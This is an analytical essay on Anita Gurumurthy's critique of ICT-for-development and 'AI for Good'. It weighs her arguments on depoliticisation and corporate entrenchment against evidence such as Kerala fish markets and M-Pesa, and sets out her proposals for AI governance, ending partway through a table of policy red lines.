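# Anita Gurumurthy's critique of "AI for Good" and technology-led development

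## Gurumurthy's earlier critique of ICT for development

Anita Gurumurthy is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru, India. She leads its research on the platform economy, the governance of data and AI, democracy in the digital age and feminist approaches to digital justice, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's short biography, *Anita Gurumurthy*. She criticises programmes that offer AI as a means to development. Her criticism predates the current interest in AI and began with village internet kiosks and mobile phones.

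Four terms recur in this debate. Information and communication technology for development (ICT4D) is the use of these technologies in development work, and the study of that use. Gurumurthy's early texts use "ICTD". Kleine and Unwin (2009), in *Technological Revolution, Evolution and New Dependencies*, prefer "ICT4D" because the word "for" forces people to say what kind of development they mean. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, with 169 targets, that UN members adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. They succeeded the Millennium Development Goals of 2000, which were the yardstick in the period this section covers. AI for Good is the claim that people should apply AI to social problems such as poverty, health and climate, together with the programmes based on that claim. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also runs a summit of that name. Techno-solutionism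 means treating a social or political problem as one that technology can solve without changing who holds power or resources. Critics use the term, and few people would apply it to their own work.

### The policy history, 2000 to 2005

Gurumurthy published the main early statement of her critique in March 2009 with Parminder Jeet Singh, a colleague at IT for Change. In *ICTD*, Gurumurthy and Singh (2009) asked whether the field of ICT for development had become "a new species of development". They had no sympathy with the old objection that poor countries need vaccines before they need email, and were glad that the debate had moved on. They argued that people with a neo-liberal outlook, which they define as a belief that markets are the best way to organise social life, had captured the field. These people, they said, had found allies in technologists who regarded computers as neutral and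 equally good for everyone.

Their history starts in 2000, when leaders of the G8 group of large industrial powers met in Japan. Much of the world expected them to act on poor countries' debts, but they instead issued the Okinawa Charter on information technology and announced a Digital Opportunity Task Force with members from outside government. Three of its partners, the consultancy Accenture, the Markle Foundation and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), then formed the Digital Opportunity Initiative. In their July 2001 report, they said ICT projects needed a business model to have any impact. Gurumurthy and Singh call this a watershed. Governments had until then been the main development agencies in poor countries, and the new scheme gave them little to do.

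Also in 2001, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) created the Global Development Alliance, which combined American aid with private companies' money and expertise. The US government built its Digital Freedom Initiative on the same model. Gurumurthy and Singh cite a success story from the initiative's website about a merchant in Senegal who used to buy from Dubai and could now, with USAID's support and the internet, buy from New Jersey. They present it, with some sarcasm, as aid that found a customer for an American seller.

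The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Kleine and Unwin count 11,000 delegates at the first meeting and more than 19,000 at the second. Developing countries hoped for money to extend access. Gurumurthy and Singh write that Northern governments, especially the United States, resisted, and that the summit weakened the case for treating basic access as a public good and a global responsibility. Aid for ICT would now go almost entirely through public-private partnerships, along with advice to deregulate telecoms. They describe the result as a "tax on development aid budgets" that paid for Northern products. Most Southern governments put up little resistance, because the ministries in charge were IT and telecoms ministries focused on exports and jobs.

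Gurumurthy and Singh quote another view, from staff at the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, who argued in 2003 that a major technical change gives poorer countries a temporary chance to catch up. The commission also doubted that theories from rich countries, with their stable economies and mature regulators, suited the region.

The chronology is sound, but Gurumurthy and Singh mostly infer motive from the sequence of events and from who wrote each document. Heeks (2009), in *The ICT4D 2.0 Manifesto*, a survey published the same year, gives a less political explanation for much the same events. Development agencies had new goals to meet, little time, and pressure to show results, so they copied an existing model, the rural telecentre, a room with one or more internet-connected computers, which Europe and North America had tried in the 1980s. Heeks adds that telecentres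 could bring sales to the technology companies that were partners in most of the forums. He describes the outcome as "failure, restriction, and anecdote". Haste probably explains much of what Gurumurthy and Singh attribute to ideology. The two accounts differ more sharply over the remedy. Heeks reports a new emphasis on making projects sustainable and scalable, while Gurumurthy and Singh count both words among the "incantations" that promote market models.

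### Depoliticisation

Gurumurthy and Singh's central criticism is depoliticisation, which means presenting a conflict of interests as a technical or managerial task on which everyone supposedly agrees. They find it first in the partnership model, which treats communities, governments and companies as equally legitimate policymakers with shared goals. A firm that sells software and a village that pays for it then count as partners, and it becomes hard even to ask which of them gains more.

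Calling technologies "tools" has a similar effect. It focuses discussion on whether people have a phone and can use it, and leaves out who owns the network and sets its rules. Gurumurthy and Singh thought this had already happened with mobile phones, whose networks were largely proprietary, unlike the open internet. They complained that operators were blocking internet calls and that ICT4D specialists took no part in the debate over network neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all content alike. The word "tool" cannot be the whole problem, since IT for Change's description of its own mission, printed at the end of the same paper, includes the phrase "as a tool" in describing its use of ICT for progressive social change.

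Mainstream telecentres also treated citizens as consumers. They sold poor people information that bore directly on their poverty, and evaluators asked whether the telecentres covered their costs and could grow. Gurumurthy and Singh regard such measures as circular, because development measured by revenue will always appear to go together with markets. They draw on the writer Seán Ó Siochrú, who had criticised a report on markets at the "bottom of the pyramid", the business term for the world's poorest consumers. The report put the ICT market among the poor at $51.4 billion and argued that poor people would pay more for better ICT, water, health, food and other goods. Ó Siochrú replied that a poor household might pay more for any one of these but could not pay more for all of them.

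This is a good argument against treating willingness to pay as a measure of welfare. But it leaves Gurumurthy and Singh with a difficulty, because they do not trust stated preferences either. They cite a study of women in francophone Africa, most of whom had not noticed how little local content was available to them, and conclude that "felt need" is a poor guide where a technology changes a whole system. They argue that choices should follow from "strategic vision", but do not explain who should supply it or how a community could tell a good vision from a bad one.

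### The Common Services Centres

The paper's example of a misguided state programme is India's Common Services Centres, a scheme for rural telecentres partly funded by the World Bank. The government put public money into the infrastructure through partnerships with private companies. According to its planning document, the scheme would include marginalised communities by reaching remote places "on a sustainable basis" and offering them "world-class services". Gurumurthy and Singh object that this reduces inclusion to physical reach, and that a centre that has to sustain itself must sell things. They argue that public funds therefore subsidise companies entering rural markets, and they could not see what the centres would do for people's rights and entitlements.

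They give no figures on who used the centres, what people paid or what the companies earned. Their case rests on the design of a programme that was still young, so it is best read as a forecast. A companion paper, *Rethinking ICTD* (Singh 2008), gives more detail on how dependence on a company might develop. It describes e-choupal, a network of village kiosks through which a large Indian commodity company bought directly from farmers. Farmers got better prices once the middlemen were gone, but other buyers slowly disappeared too, and the company came to control both the trading platform and the farmers' information. Singh contrasts this with e-Krishi, a Kerala state government scheme that offered a neutral public platform for trading produce and supported farmers' clubs. E-Krishi was also a market, and its managers were proud of it. Singh drew on field visits by IT for Change, but the claim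 that e-choupal's price gains would not last was a prediction.

### What Gurumurthy and Singh favoured

Much of the 2009 paper describes projects that Gurumurthy and Singh admired. In Gujarat, the organisation Anandi showed the wider community autobiographical videos by women targeted as witches, and started a public discussion of women's status. In Mahiti Manthana, a project in South India, residents built and kept their own databases and used them to claim entitlements from the authorities. The Bukidnon people in the Philippines used digital mapping to press claims to ancestral land.

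Other examples came from governments. India's rural employment guarantee gives people a legal right to paid public work, and the state of Andhra Pradesh ran it through an internet system open to public view. In Chhattisgarh, anyone could register a mobile number for a particular ration shop and receive a text message at each stage of the grain's journey there, which made theft easier to spot. Gurumurthy and Singh distrust mobile phones elsewhere, but their objection was to companies selling services to individuals. They were enthusiastic about the technology where it helped people make claims on the state or on each other. However, they report no measured results for any of these projects, though they had criticised the rest of the field for its weak evidence.

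### Fish markets in Kerala and mobile money in Kenya

By this time the mobile phone was the strongest evidence for market-led development, and Gurumurthy addressed it directly. Gurumurthy (2009), in *Social Enterprise to Mobiles*, responded to the second Harvard Forum, a dialogue on technology and poverty for which Canada's development research agency prepared a background paper (IDRC, 2009). In a later journal article, *From social enterprises to mobiles*, Gurumurthy (2010) drew on policy texts and IT for Change's field experience. Its subtitle accused the field of "seeking a peg" on which to hang a "premeditated" theory, meaning that advocates had already settled on the market and the phone was their latest proof. In December of that year, at the field's main conference in London, Gurumurthy (2010) began *Thoughts on the critical research agendas in ICTD* with Aristotle's remark that wealth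 is useful only for the sake of something else.

The best-known evidence on the other side was already in print. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, studied sardine fishing in northern Kerala, where boats at sea had no way of knowing prices along the coast. On one January morning in 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyer and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers at two beaches within fifteen kilometres were about to leave with nothing. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units at 15 beach markets every week from September 1996 to May 2001. Phone service reached three stretches of coast at different times, in 1997, 1998 and 2000, and this allowed a simple comparison:

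effect of phones = (change where service arrived) − (change over the same period elsewhere)

Before phones, every boat sold at its local beach. Afterwards, about a third sold somewhere else on a given day. The spread of prices across markets (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) fell from 60–70 per cent to 15 per cent or less. The share of boats unable to sell their catch fell from 5–8 per cent to zero. Profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumer prices fell by 4 per cent. Boats without phones gained too, by 97 rupees a day compared with 184 for boats with phones, because their local beach was no longer glutted. Jensen concluded that private provision had worked because it was profitable, and that this might explain why internet kiosks run by governments and charities often did badly.

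These results count against Gurumurthy and Singh's statement that the field's market premises lacked evidence, and against any suggestion that paid services help only those who pay. Gurumurthy and Singh do not discuss Jensen's study, although it had appeared two years earlier in a leading economics journal.

Later fieldwork supported part of Gurumurthy and Singh's argument, that institutions matter. For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) spent three months in Kerala in 2012 and conducted 80 formal interviews. They accepted Jensen's finding on prices and asked why fishers had been free to act on what they learned. In earlier decades, middlemen had lent money to boat owners and taken the catch at a price the middlemen set, so those fishers would have gained nothing from hearing of a better offer elsewhere. Fishers' cooperatives,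 unions and a state-sponsored federation had weakened this arrangement by lending money for boats and supplying auctioneers who worked on the fishers' behalf. Price information still mattered most to the large boats. These findings fit the view of Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, that technology mainly magnifies institutional forces already present.

The second case is M-Pesa, a Kenyan service launched in 2007 that lets people store and send money by phone and deposit or withdraw cash through local agents. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Suri and Jack followed households through five survey rounds between 2008 and 2014. They compared households that gained many agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with those that gained few. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2 per cent of the country's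 total, out of extreme poverty and had led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main occupation. The gains were largest in households headed by women, where gaining six nearby agents rather than none was associated with 18.5 per cent higher consumption per person and an extreme poverty rate 9.2 percentage points lower.

MIT News noted that the national figure is an extrapolation from the sample, and the mechanism remained unclear. The survey began with 3,000 households and ended with 1,608, partly because the researchers dropped Nairobi. When Suri and Jack looked at growth in consumption instead of its level, they found no average effect, only an effect for households headed by women.

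Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere went much further in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, calling the findings extremely problematic. They argued that Suri and Jack had ignored the high failure rate of small Kenyan businesses, the trade that new shopkeepers take from old ones, and rising debt. The objection about business failure seems the weakest, since if a household's shop had failed by 2014, its consumption that year would reflect the loss. Lost trade matters if the shopkeepers who lost it lived where few agents had opened, because their losses would then make households in areas with more agents look better off by comparison. Debt is harder to dismiss, because borrowed money raises consumption in the year people spend it, and M-Pesa users could get loans with a few taps.

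Bateman and colleagues also point out that M-Pesa grew out of a £1 million award from the British aid department to Vodafone. Kenya's case is therefore less of a pure market success than the Kerala phones, and it fairly closely resembles the public-private partnerships in the 2009 paper. If Suri and Jack are even roughly right, such a partnership can reduce poverty, which Gurumurthy and Singh gave readers little reason to expect. Singh had a different concern about e-choupal, that people could gain at first but later have only one company to deal with, which neither Jensen nor Suri and Jack set out to measure.

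## The argument against AI as a development solution

Between 2018 and 2026, Gurumurthy and several co-authors made an argument about data platforms and AI in talks, magazine essays and submissions to the UN. It resembles Singh's concern about e-choupal but is much broader. They seldom mention "AI for Good" by name. In 2023 Gurumurthy criticised "determinism", the belief that digital technology brings progress by itself, and in 2026 she criticised "AI solutionism".

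Put in order, the argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Development agencies increasingly promote digital technology as a remedy for underdevelopment, inequality and climate change, as Gurumurthy and Korjan observed in *The Digital Inflection Point* (2023).
2. What people gain from AI depends on who owns the data and the platforms and who sets their rules. Gurumurthy argued this in a March 2020 essay for openDemocracy, which the online magazine Bot Populi republished.
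3. Efforts to make AI "responsible" mostly sidestep these differences in power and resources. Gurumurthy and Deepti Bharthur make this criticism in IT for Change's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023).
4. A few very large companies, mostly American or Chinese, dominate AI, according to the same paper by Gurumurthy and Bharthur.
5. These companies keep the knowledge that makes data valuable, and countries without bargaining power cannot make them share it, as Gurumurthy and Korjan contend.
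6. Programmes that bring the companies' technology to new users also bring the companies data, customers and experience. Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, the deputy director of IT for Change, apply this point to corporate philanthropy in Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, published in March 2026.

The argument's conclusion is that unless ownership and rules change, AI programmes will not bring fair development and may make poor countries more dependent on the companies that supply them. Gurumurthy and Korjan come closest to stating this outright.

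### Two separate claims

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that offering AI as a solution depoliticises development. Premises 4 to 6 support a claim about corporate entrenchment, in which a development programme makes users, governments or data more dependent on a particular company. Either claim could be true without the other.

A tool for settling refugees shows how AI could depoliticise a decision without locking governments in to a vendor. Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab used past settlement records from the United States and Switzerland to predict where a refugee was likely to do well, and offered the tool free to governments and charities. In *What "datafication" means for the right to development*, Gurumurthy and Bharthur (2018) counted it among the "AI for good" initiatives that seek social justice, but they feared that help for refugees might one day depend on a predicted ability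 to fit in. A government could then present a political decision about whom to admit as the result of a calculation.

Entrenchment can also happen during an open political fight. Gurumurthy and Chami describe how, in the second half of 2025, the US government threatened India with 50 per cent tariffs and pressed it to give up its rights to tax digital services and to regulate data leaving the country. If India gave way, American companies would have a firmer hold on its market.

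The claims reinforce each other, since talk of shared goals discourages questions about contracts, and companies that fund research and policy work help shape that talk. But they need different evidence. Testing for depoliticisation means looking at which decisions a programme leaves open to the people it affects, while testing for entrenchment requires information on contracts, prices, data flows and the cost of changing supplier. A programme could save lives and still have both effects, so good health results would count against the overall conclusion without refuting either claim.

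### Technology transfer and platforms

Gurumurthy and Amay Korjan give the fullest account of entrenchment in "The Digital Inflection Point". They wrote it for a network of German environment and development organisations, which printed an abridged translation in Forum Umwelt und Entwicklung's *Tech[no]fixes* (2023). That issue closed for editing on 19 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but the companies Gurumurthy and Korjan had in mind were mainly Amazon, Uber and Airbnb.

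They begin with technology transfer, in which a country acquires a foreign technology along with the skill to make and improve it. Drawing on the scholars Ha-Joon Chang and Calestous Juma, they argue that transfer worked mostly for countries that were already growing and had a market that foreign companies wanted, such as the United States in its early development and the East Asian economies of the 1990s. These countries' governments could require foreign companies to share know-how in return for access to the market. A government competing with its neighbours for foreign investment lacks that bargaining power, and ends up offering cheaper and less protected workers.

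In their view, digital platforms make transfer even harder. A platform company records a sector's transactions, analyses them centrally and uses the results to run the market, becoming the sector's "brain". Local people can use an app, but the company keeps the analysis, and the data leave the country. The first company to start gathers the most data, takes a huge share of the market and drives out local competitors.

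Aid for digital inclusion pays to get people online, where the services mostly belong to existing platforms. Gurumurthy and Korjan write that such aid "could therefore conceal a more cynical agenda" of signing up new populations for data mining. They raise this as a possibility and do not name an aid programme that did it.

In the 2020 openDemocracy essay, Gurumurthy wrote that newer trade deals, including the trans-Pacific CPTPP, create another obstacle to bargaining by denying developing countries access to algorithms and source code. A government bound by such a deal could not make the demands East Asian governments once made, even if it had the market to back them.

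The point about bargaining power seems right, and it implies that "the Global South" is too broad a category, since India has a market that companies want and most small countries do not. The account of platforms is less consistent. Gurumurthy and Korjan describe companies that take over whole markets and, a page or so later, companies with falling share prices and no clear route to profit. A company might dominate a sector while losing money, but not for long.

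Gurumurthy and Korjan also do not address what people gain by using technology that someone else owns. Kerala's fishers earned more by using phone networks that they neither owned nor knew how to build. Gurumurthy and Korjan could reply that users gain less than owners, and less securely, but they would need to show this.

Developers can adapt open-source models without buying access from a single supplier, but Gurumurthy and Bharthur argued in 2023 that most of these models still depend on large companies for money, computing power or training data. Their argument is reasonable, but two of their three examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was then releasing its leading models as open source.

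The most concrete evidence of dependence comes from IT for Change's 2019 research on online travel agencies, which Gurumurthy summarised in Bot Populi. Small hotels could join a platform and accept deep discounts that did not work for them, or stay off it and risk isolation. In the Himalayas, hiking guides who had run their own businesses became a pool of small contractors for the platform. Gurumurthy gave no figures, and the platforms were commercial services, so the research illustrates how dependence develops but does not show that development programmes cause it.

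Gurumurthy cites a partnership between Google DeepMind and Britain's National Health Service that was meant to improve care. In 2017 UK regulators held that it had broken the law by sharing data too broadly. She argued that similar partnerships in developing countries could cause a "data exodus" to corporate laboratories, often with very little protection for privacy. Weak regulators would be less likely to catch such a mistake.

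### Climate-smart agriculture

Gurumurthy and Korjan cite climate-smart agriculture as an example of a solution that strengthens its suppliers. The World Bank and others use the term for farming meant to raise output, withstand a changing climate and cut emissions. They write that large industrial interests back it and that it often includes monoculture, factory farming and genetically modified crops. A farmer who adopts such a package has to buy it from agribusiness and seed companies. Gurumurthy and Korjan blame these companies for ruining farmers' livelihoods and reducing crop variety, so in their view the programme rewards businesses that helped cause the problem.

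Gurumurthy and Korjan cite research by ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, on how digital farming helps investors create and trade "green" financial assets. They report ETC Group's conclusion that these arrangements "lock farmers into practices dictated by corporations". Carbon credits illustrate how this might work. A credit pays for a particular practice, such as leaving soil unploughed, and the buyer wants proof, which sensors and satellites can supply. The farmer has to keep to that practice to remain eligible for the money.

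Both claims apply to this example. Who should bear the cost of climate change is a question for farmers, companies and rich countries to fight over. The programme turns it into a question of farming technique, and the companies that sell the technique gain customers.

The example is thin evidence, though. Gurumurthy and Korjan do not name a programme, a company or a place, and much of what they object to, such as monoculture, is far older than digital farming. Singh's account of e-choupal was more persuasive because it followed one buyer in one market. A proper test would be whether farmers in a given programme can change supplier and take their records with them. In 2018 Gurumurthy and Bharthur welcomed the Indian government's plan for a public portal of farm data and predictions, so she does not oppose digital farming as such.

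### Fairness, responsibility and product safety

Gurumurthy and Bharthur's 2018 article starts from the UN declaration on the right to development, which defines development as a process that improves everyone's well-being through their "active, free and meaningful participation". They complained that discussion of development had become "increasingly technical". Their examples include the selective use of SDG indicators to measure complex goals, and consent to data collection, which means little to a person who depends on state welfare and cannot refuse. If development includes participation, a programme that gives people no say falls short even when its service works.

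In February 2020 Gurumurthy made this argument to computer scientists in a keynote at the AI, Ethics and Society conference. According to IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, she told them that AI governance needed new frameworks to deal with data ownership and economic democracy, and that the economics of digital intelligence and the politics of development were "two sides of the same coin".

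The openDemocracy essays followed in March. In the first, Gurumurthy credited research on fairness with "crucial contributions", including work on biased training data, scores that predict reoffending, and facial recognition. But she objected that researchers treated each AI system as closed. She distinguished "endogenous" disputes, about the settings of a particular system, from "exogenous" ones, about how AI reorganises the market around it.

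An auditor might find that a platform's ranking algorithm applies the same rule to every Himalayan hotel, and an engineer might correct any bias in it. The small hotelier would still have to accept the discount, because the customers are on the platform. Gurumurthy wrote that such effects "are not technical bugs that can be fixed". She extended the point to government in the second essay, also republished by Bot Populi, writing that technical choices cannot fix the algorithmic management of citizens.

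This is the most useful part of her critique because anyone assessing an AI programme can use it to ask who would still lose if the system worked perfectly. She somewhat overstates how much others had neglected this issue, since the gap was mainly in AI ethics. By her own account, some scholars were already asking how algorithms affect society, and competition authorities in the United States, Europe, South Africa and India were looking into platform markets.

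By 2023 the favoured term was "Responsible AI", which the OECD, development agencies and companies all promoted. In a submission that year to the UN technology envoy's office, Gurumurthy and Bharthur argued that powerful organisations use the term to avoid liability and that it "ends up as benign 'product safety' considerations". An audit can find a fault in one part of a system, and a person harmed by the system can seek redress, but neither process shows who decided to use AI or who profits from it.

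Their examples do not fit this criticism very well. One is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used an automated process to pursue welfare recipients for debts, many of which they did not owe. Gurumurthy and Bharthur trace such failures to a lack of due diligence. In another example, managers tell frontline workers to trust an AI system over their own judgement and then blame them for its errors. Stricter product safety rules would have helped in both cases. Product safety is also not always benign, since carmakers and drug companies have faced recalls and lawsuits over it.

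A small UN survey is better evidence of depoliticisation. In August 2024 the technology envoy's office asked what AI might contribute to science, the economy and the SDGs. IT for Change (2024) pointed out that the survey asked only about possible positive effects, so anyone who expected to lose from AI had nowhere to say so. In its reply, IT for Change described "tremendous opportunities" for the SDGs, gave examples, and added that structural barriers kept many countries and communities from benefiting.

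### Company philanthropy

Gurumurthy and Chami updated the argument in March 2026, in an essay written ahead of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They object that promoters of AI solutionism treat harms as "aberrations, things to tinker with" on the way to technological deliverance. The essay extends Gurumurthy's 2020 point about bugs in individual systems to the industry's general outlook.

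Gurumurthy and Chami also write that, as rich countries go back on their aid commitments, corporate philanthropy "is raising its head as the saviour". OpenAI launched a $50 million fund for nonprofits in July 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Amazon and Meta offered money, tools or infrastructure, and Google announced a grant for AI projects in government. Gurumurthy and Chami do not compare these sums with the aid that governments withdrew. Even so, an organisation that builds its work around one company's free tools or infrastructure may find it expensive to switch, a risk that cash does not carry.

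Gurumurthy and Chami quote Anthropic as admitting that its work with nonprofits serves its wider AI development, and they use this to show the companies' motives. The quotation, from an article on that work in Fortune (2025), is selective. The sentence before it called the work central to Anthropic's mission, and the quoted sentence began "But it also serves our broader work in AI development". Gurumurthy and Chami omit the sentence on mission and the word "also", which makes a second benefit look like the whole reason.

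The point still holds after the correction, because the company says it learns from organisations serving vulnerable people and applies the lessons elsewhere. But Gurumurthy and Chami next make a much larger claim, that the South has become a testing ground whose data, labour and natural resources flow to Big Tech. The company's lessons concerned privacy, trust and responsible use, and they do not establish that claim.

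They also call catching up impossible for most of the world. About two-thirds of data centres are in the United States, China or Europe, and Africa has less than 1 per cent of capacity. They add that in some countries a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, costs 60–75 per cent of annual output per person. That comparison is not very informative, because governments and universities do not buy equipment with one person's income. The harder problem is paying for thousands of chips and the electricity to run them.

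### The Seoul promises and the India summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen technology companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and hold back any model that exceeded them. Gurumurthy and Chami call these "empty promises that did not see the light of day", but they are wrong about publication. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, four of the five signatories that Gurumurthy and Chami name. The fifth, Zhipu AI, is one of six companies that had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

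The essay could fairly have called the frameworks incomplete. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, and conditions for halting a model's release in nine. Most of the frameworks deal with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company could keep every promise in such a document and still squeeze small hotels or farmers, which fits Gurumurthy's view that safety has become a narrow technical subject. The mistake about Seoul therefore barely weakens the argument about development, but it makes the essay a poor guide to what companies have done about safety.

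The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series held in the Global South. Gurumurthy and Chami judged that its organisers had set out to "ruffle no feathers" and win prestige. The two writers had hoped India would bring together countries committed to digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or community to set its own rules for data, infrastructure and AI. Instead, they write, the outcome suited India and the large American companies, and the final declaration relied on "industry-led voluntary measures".

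*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Nidhi Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, confirms the main facts. Ninety-two countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the voluntary declaration. It did not contain the word "safety", which had appeared fifteen times in the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The summit also prompted announcements of more than $200 billion in AI investment. The phrase about voluntary measures is accurate but incomplete, because the declaration also called for "appropriate policy frameworks" that promote the public interest.

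The Carnegie researchers draw a more favourable conclusion. They think India showed that the companies building the most advanced models need not set the agenda alone, and they point to a charter on wider access to AI resources that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed. They also report that India plans to have 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, which suggests that "impossible" is too strong for at least one developing country. But the charter is voluntary too, and the Carnegie account gives Gurumurthy and Chami no reason to change their minds on the question they care about most, whether anyone took on a binding obligation in Delhi. Gurumurthy and Chami also believe India could have led a stronger coalition, but this is harder to assess because they do not say which governments would have joined while the United States was threatening tariffs.

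Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, also committed voluntarily in Delhi to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to test their models better in underrepresented languages. Speakers of those languages should get better tools, and the companies should get products they can sell in more places. Whether this entrenches the companies depends on whether those speakers will have another supplier.

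## What Gurumurthy proposes instead

In her February 2020 keynote, Gurumurthy gave four criteria for AI that would serve development: sustainable datafication, economic democracy, multiple value imaginaries and nested sovereignty. She does not want poor countries to do without AI.

Datafication is the conversion of everyday activity into data, and making it sustainable implies limiting it. Someone reviewing a project would ask which records the service needs and when it will delete them. Economic democracy means that the people whose work and data create value share in the income and the decisions. The reviewer would also ask who earns money if the project succeeds and whether users have a vote on its terms.

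"Multiple value imaginaries" means that communities differ about what is worth having. If a farm advice service tries to maximise yield, it matters who chose that goal and whether a village that cares more about saving water could change it. Nested sovereignty places authority at several levels, from the village to the UN, so the question is which levels can alter the system or switch it off.

The criteria are not ranked and can conflict. For example, a government that wants to keep farm data away from foreign companies may have to build a large database of its own.

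### Rights and public oversight

In their 2023 paper for IT for Change, Gurumurthy and Bharthur recommended institutions that would ask such questions. They want a compulsory assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone builds a model. An assessor of Robodebt, which estimated fortnightly incomes by averaging a year's pay, could have asked in advance what would happen to a casual worker whose pay varied. An early assessment is less useful for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot foresee everything people will do with it. The periodic public audits that Gurumurthy and Bharthur also recommend would matter more for those models.

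They would place a duty of care on "the most powerful actor/s in the ecosystem", to shift blame upward from the frontline worker. That actor is not always easy to identify. When a ministry buys a service that a local firm has built on an American company's model, the ministry chooses whom to use it on, but the American company probably knows most about the model's faults.

Gurumurthy and Bharthur propose independent national bodies that would consult different groups and decide whether a particular use of AI is necessary. This is the paper's best answer to depoliticisation, because it makes refusing the technology a legitimate result. They do not explain who would appoint the members or whether a minister could overrule them. A more modest proposal would be easier to adopt. Officials who use AI to help decide a case would have to record their reasons, and the system would have to flag the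 information they need to check its inference.

Gurumurthy and Bharthur also want collective rights alongside individual ones. A farmer can refuse to share data, but a company may still be able to estimate that farm's yield from the neighbours' records. A right that the village holds jointly could cover such estimates. But someone has to exercise that right for the village, and a cooperative's board might sell the data over some members' objections. The paper leaves open whose right would prevail.

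### Public money and the AI commons

The 2023 paper proposes that governments fund AI as well as regulate it, with aid budgets and international financial institutions paying for AI research in developing countries. In 2009, Gurumurthy and Singh objected to aid that brought customers to Northern companies. Research grants would have the same effect if they were spent mostly on American cloud services.

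A global centre would work on urgent development problems. It would be modelled on the International Space Station and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Sharing equipment makes sense when few countries could afford it alone. But CERN has no commercial rival in running particle accelerators, while an AI centre would have to compete with companies for staff.

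The centre would be part of an AI commons, a shared resource of data, models and computing power with rules on access and contributing back. IT for Change would attach conditions to the use of government data, including limits on purpose and an expiry date. Companies that build on a common pool of data would have to contribute to it.

Suppose a state agriculture department lets a company use its photographs of diseased crops. The department could restrict their use to diagnosing crop disease, end the permission after five years and require the company to hand over the finished model. The expiry date would be hard to apply because the photographs would already have shaped the model, and deleting them would not undo that, so the permission would have to cover the model too. The duty to give back would also need a minimum, or a company could claim to have met it by offering the department a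 discount.

In their March 2026 essay for Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami addressed their argument to the UN. They want a binding global agreement, a precautionary approach to AI and a "concrete mechanism" to support the Global South. They would divide the burden according to "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which every country has obligations, but those with more power, or more responsibility for the damage, have greater ones.

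The division would have to differ from the one used for climate change. China counts as a developing country under the UN climate convention, but Chinese companies are among the leaders in AI. Gurumurthy and Chami don't propose a formula or an amount of money.

### Local AI and the New Deal

In June 2025 IT for Change and the UN's trade and development agency held a session on "Local AI" at the Internet Governance Forum. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #64 Local AI Policy Pathways for Sustainable Digital Economies* (2025), Gurumurthy began with the tension between countries' very unequal AI capabilities and AI's growing demands on energy and the climate. Those demands would increase further if every country tried to catch up by building giant data centres. As IT for Change summarises it, her outline of Local AI combined energy-efficient computing, fair rules for data, algorithms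 that respect different kinds of knowledge, and economic policies that support innovation by communities.

A conference in Bengaluru that autumn, with about 50 researchers, technologists and policymakers, led to a one-page manifesto, IT for Change's *ReGen AI*, with the subtitle "A New Deal for the AI Economy". It has four headings:

- Meaningful and dignified work: labour rights and due process for everyone whose work an algorithm manages, and support for platforms that workers lead.
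- Diversified economies: industrial policy, public procurement and competition law that shift markets away from the largest cloud companies.
- Pluralistic knowledge societies: communities as authorities on their own knowledge, "not merely data sources", with changes to intellectual property rules.
- Planetary flourishing: accountability for environmental effects over a system's whole life, and restraint in deciding where to use AI.

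CIPESA (2026), which works on digital policy in eastern and southern Africa, endorsed the manifesto. It sets a direction, but a ministry could not use it to decide whether to approve a project.

### Baselines and red lines

*AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) is much more specific. Shobhit S. and Sanjay work at IT for Change and based the brief on a roundtable of more than 40 people in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. Gurumurthy took part in the roundtable and designed the project with three others, but she did not write the brief.

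A red line in AI policy usually means a ban on a particular use, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Shobhit S. and Sanjay extend the term to the way people make and supply a system. They set baselines that AI must meet and red lines beyond which a breach makes a system unacceptable. A harmless chatbot could cross a red line if the people who labelled its training data had no labour protection.

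The table condenses all 22 headings of the brief. The last column is an assessment of whether a regulator could apply each rule without first choosing a number or defining a disputed term.

| Subject | Baseline | Red line | Enforceable as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets: innovation | Support for public, academic and small-firm models | Market structures that entrench concentration | No |
| Markets: inputs | Fair access to computing power, data and skilled staff | Exclusive or preferential control that keeps others out | Partly |
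| Markets: conduct | Competition rules that apply before harm occurs | Self-preferencing, buying up potential rivals, exclusive deals, bundling and lock-in that extend dominance | Yes |
| Markets: infrastructure | States keep the power to set terms for essential digital infrastructure | Exclusive private control that undermines accountability and human rights | No |
| Markets: local capacity | Procurement that builds domestic skills | Adoption that entrenches dependence without building them | No |
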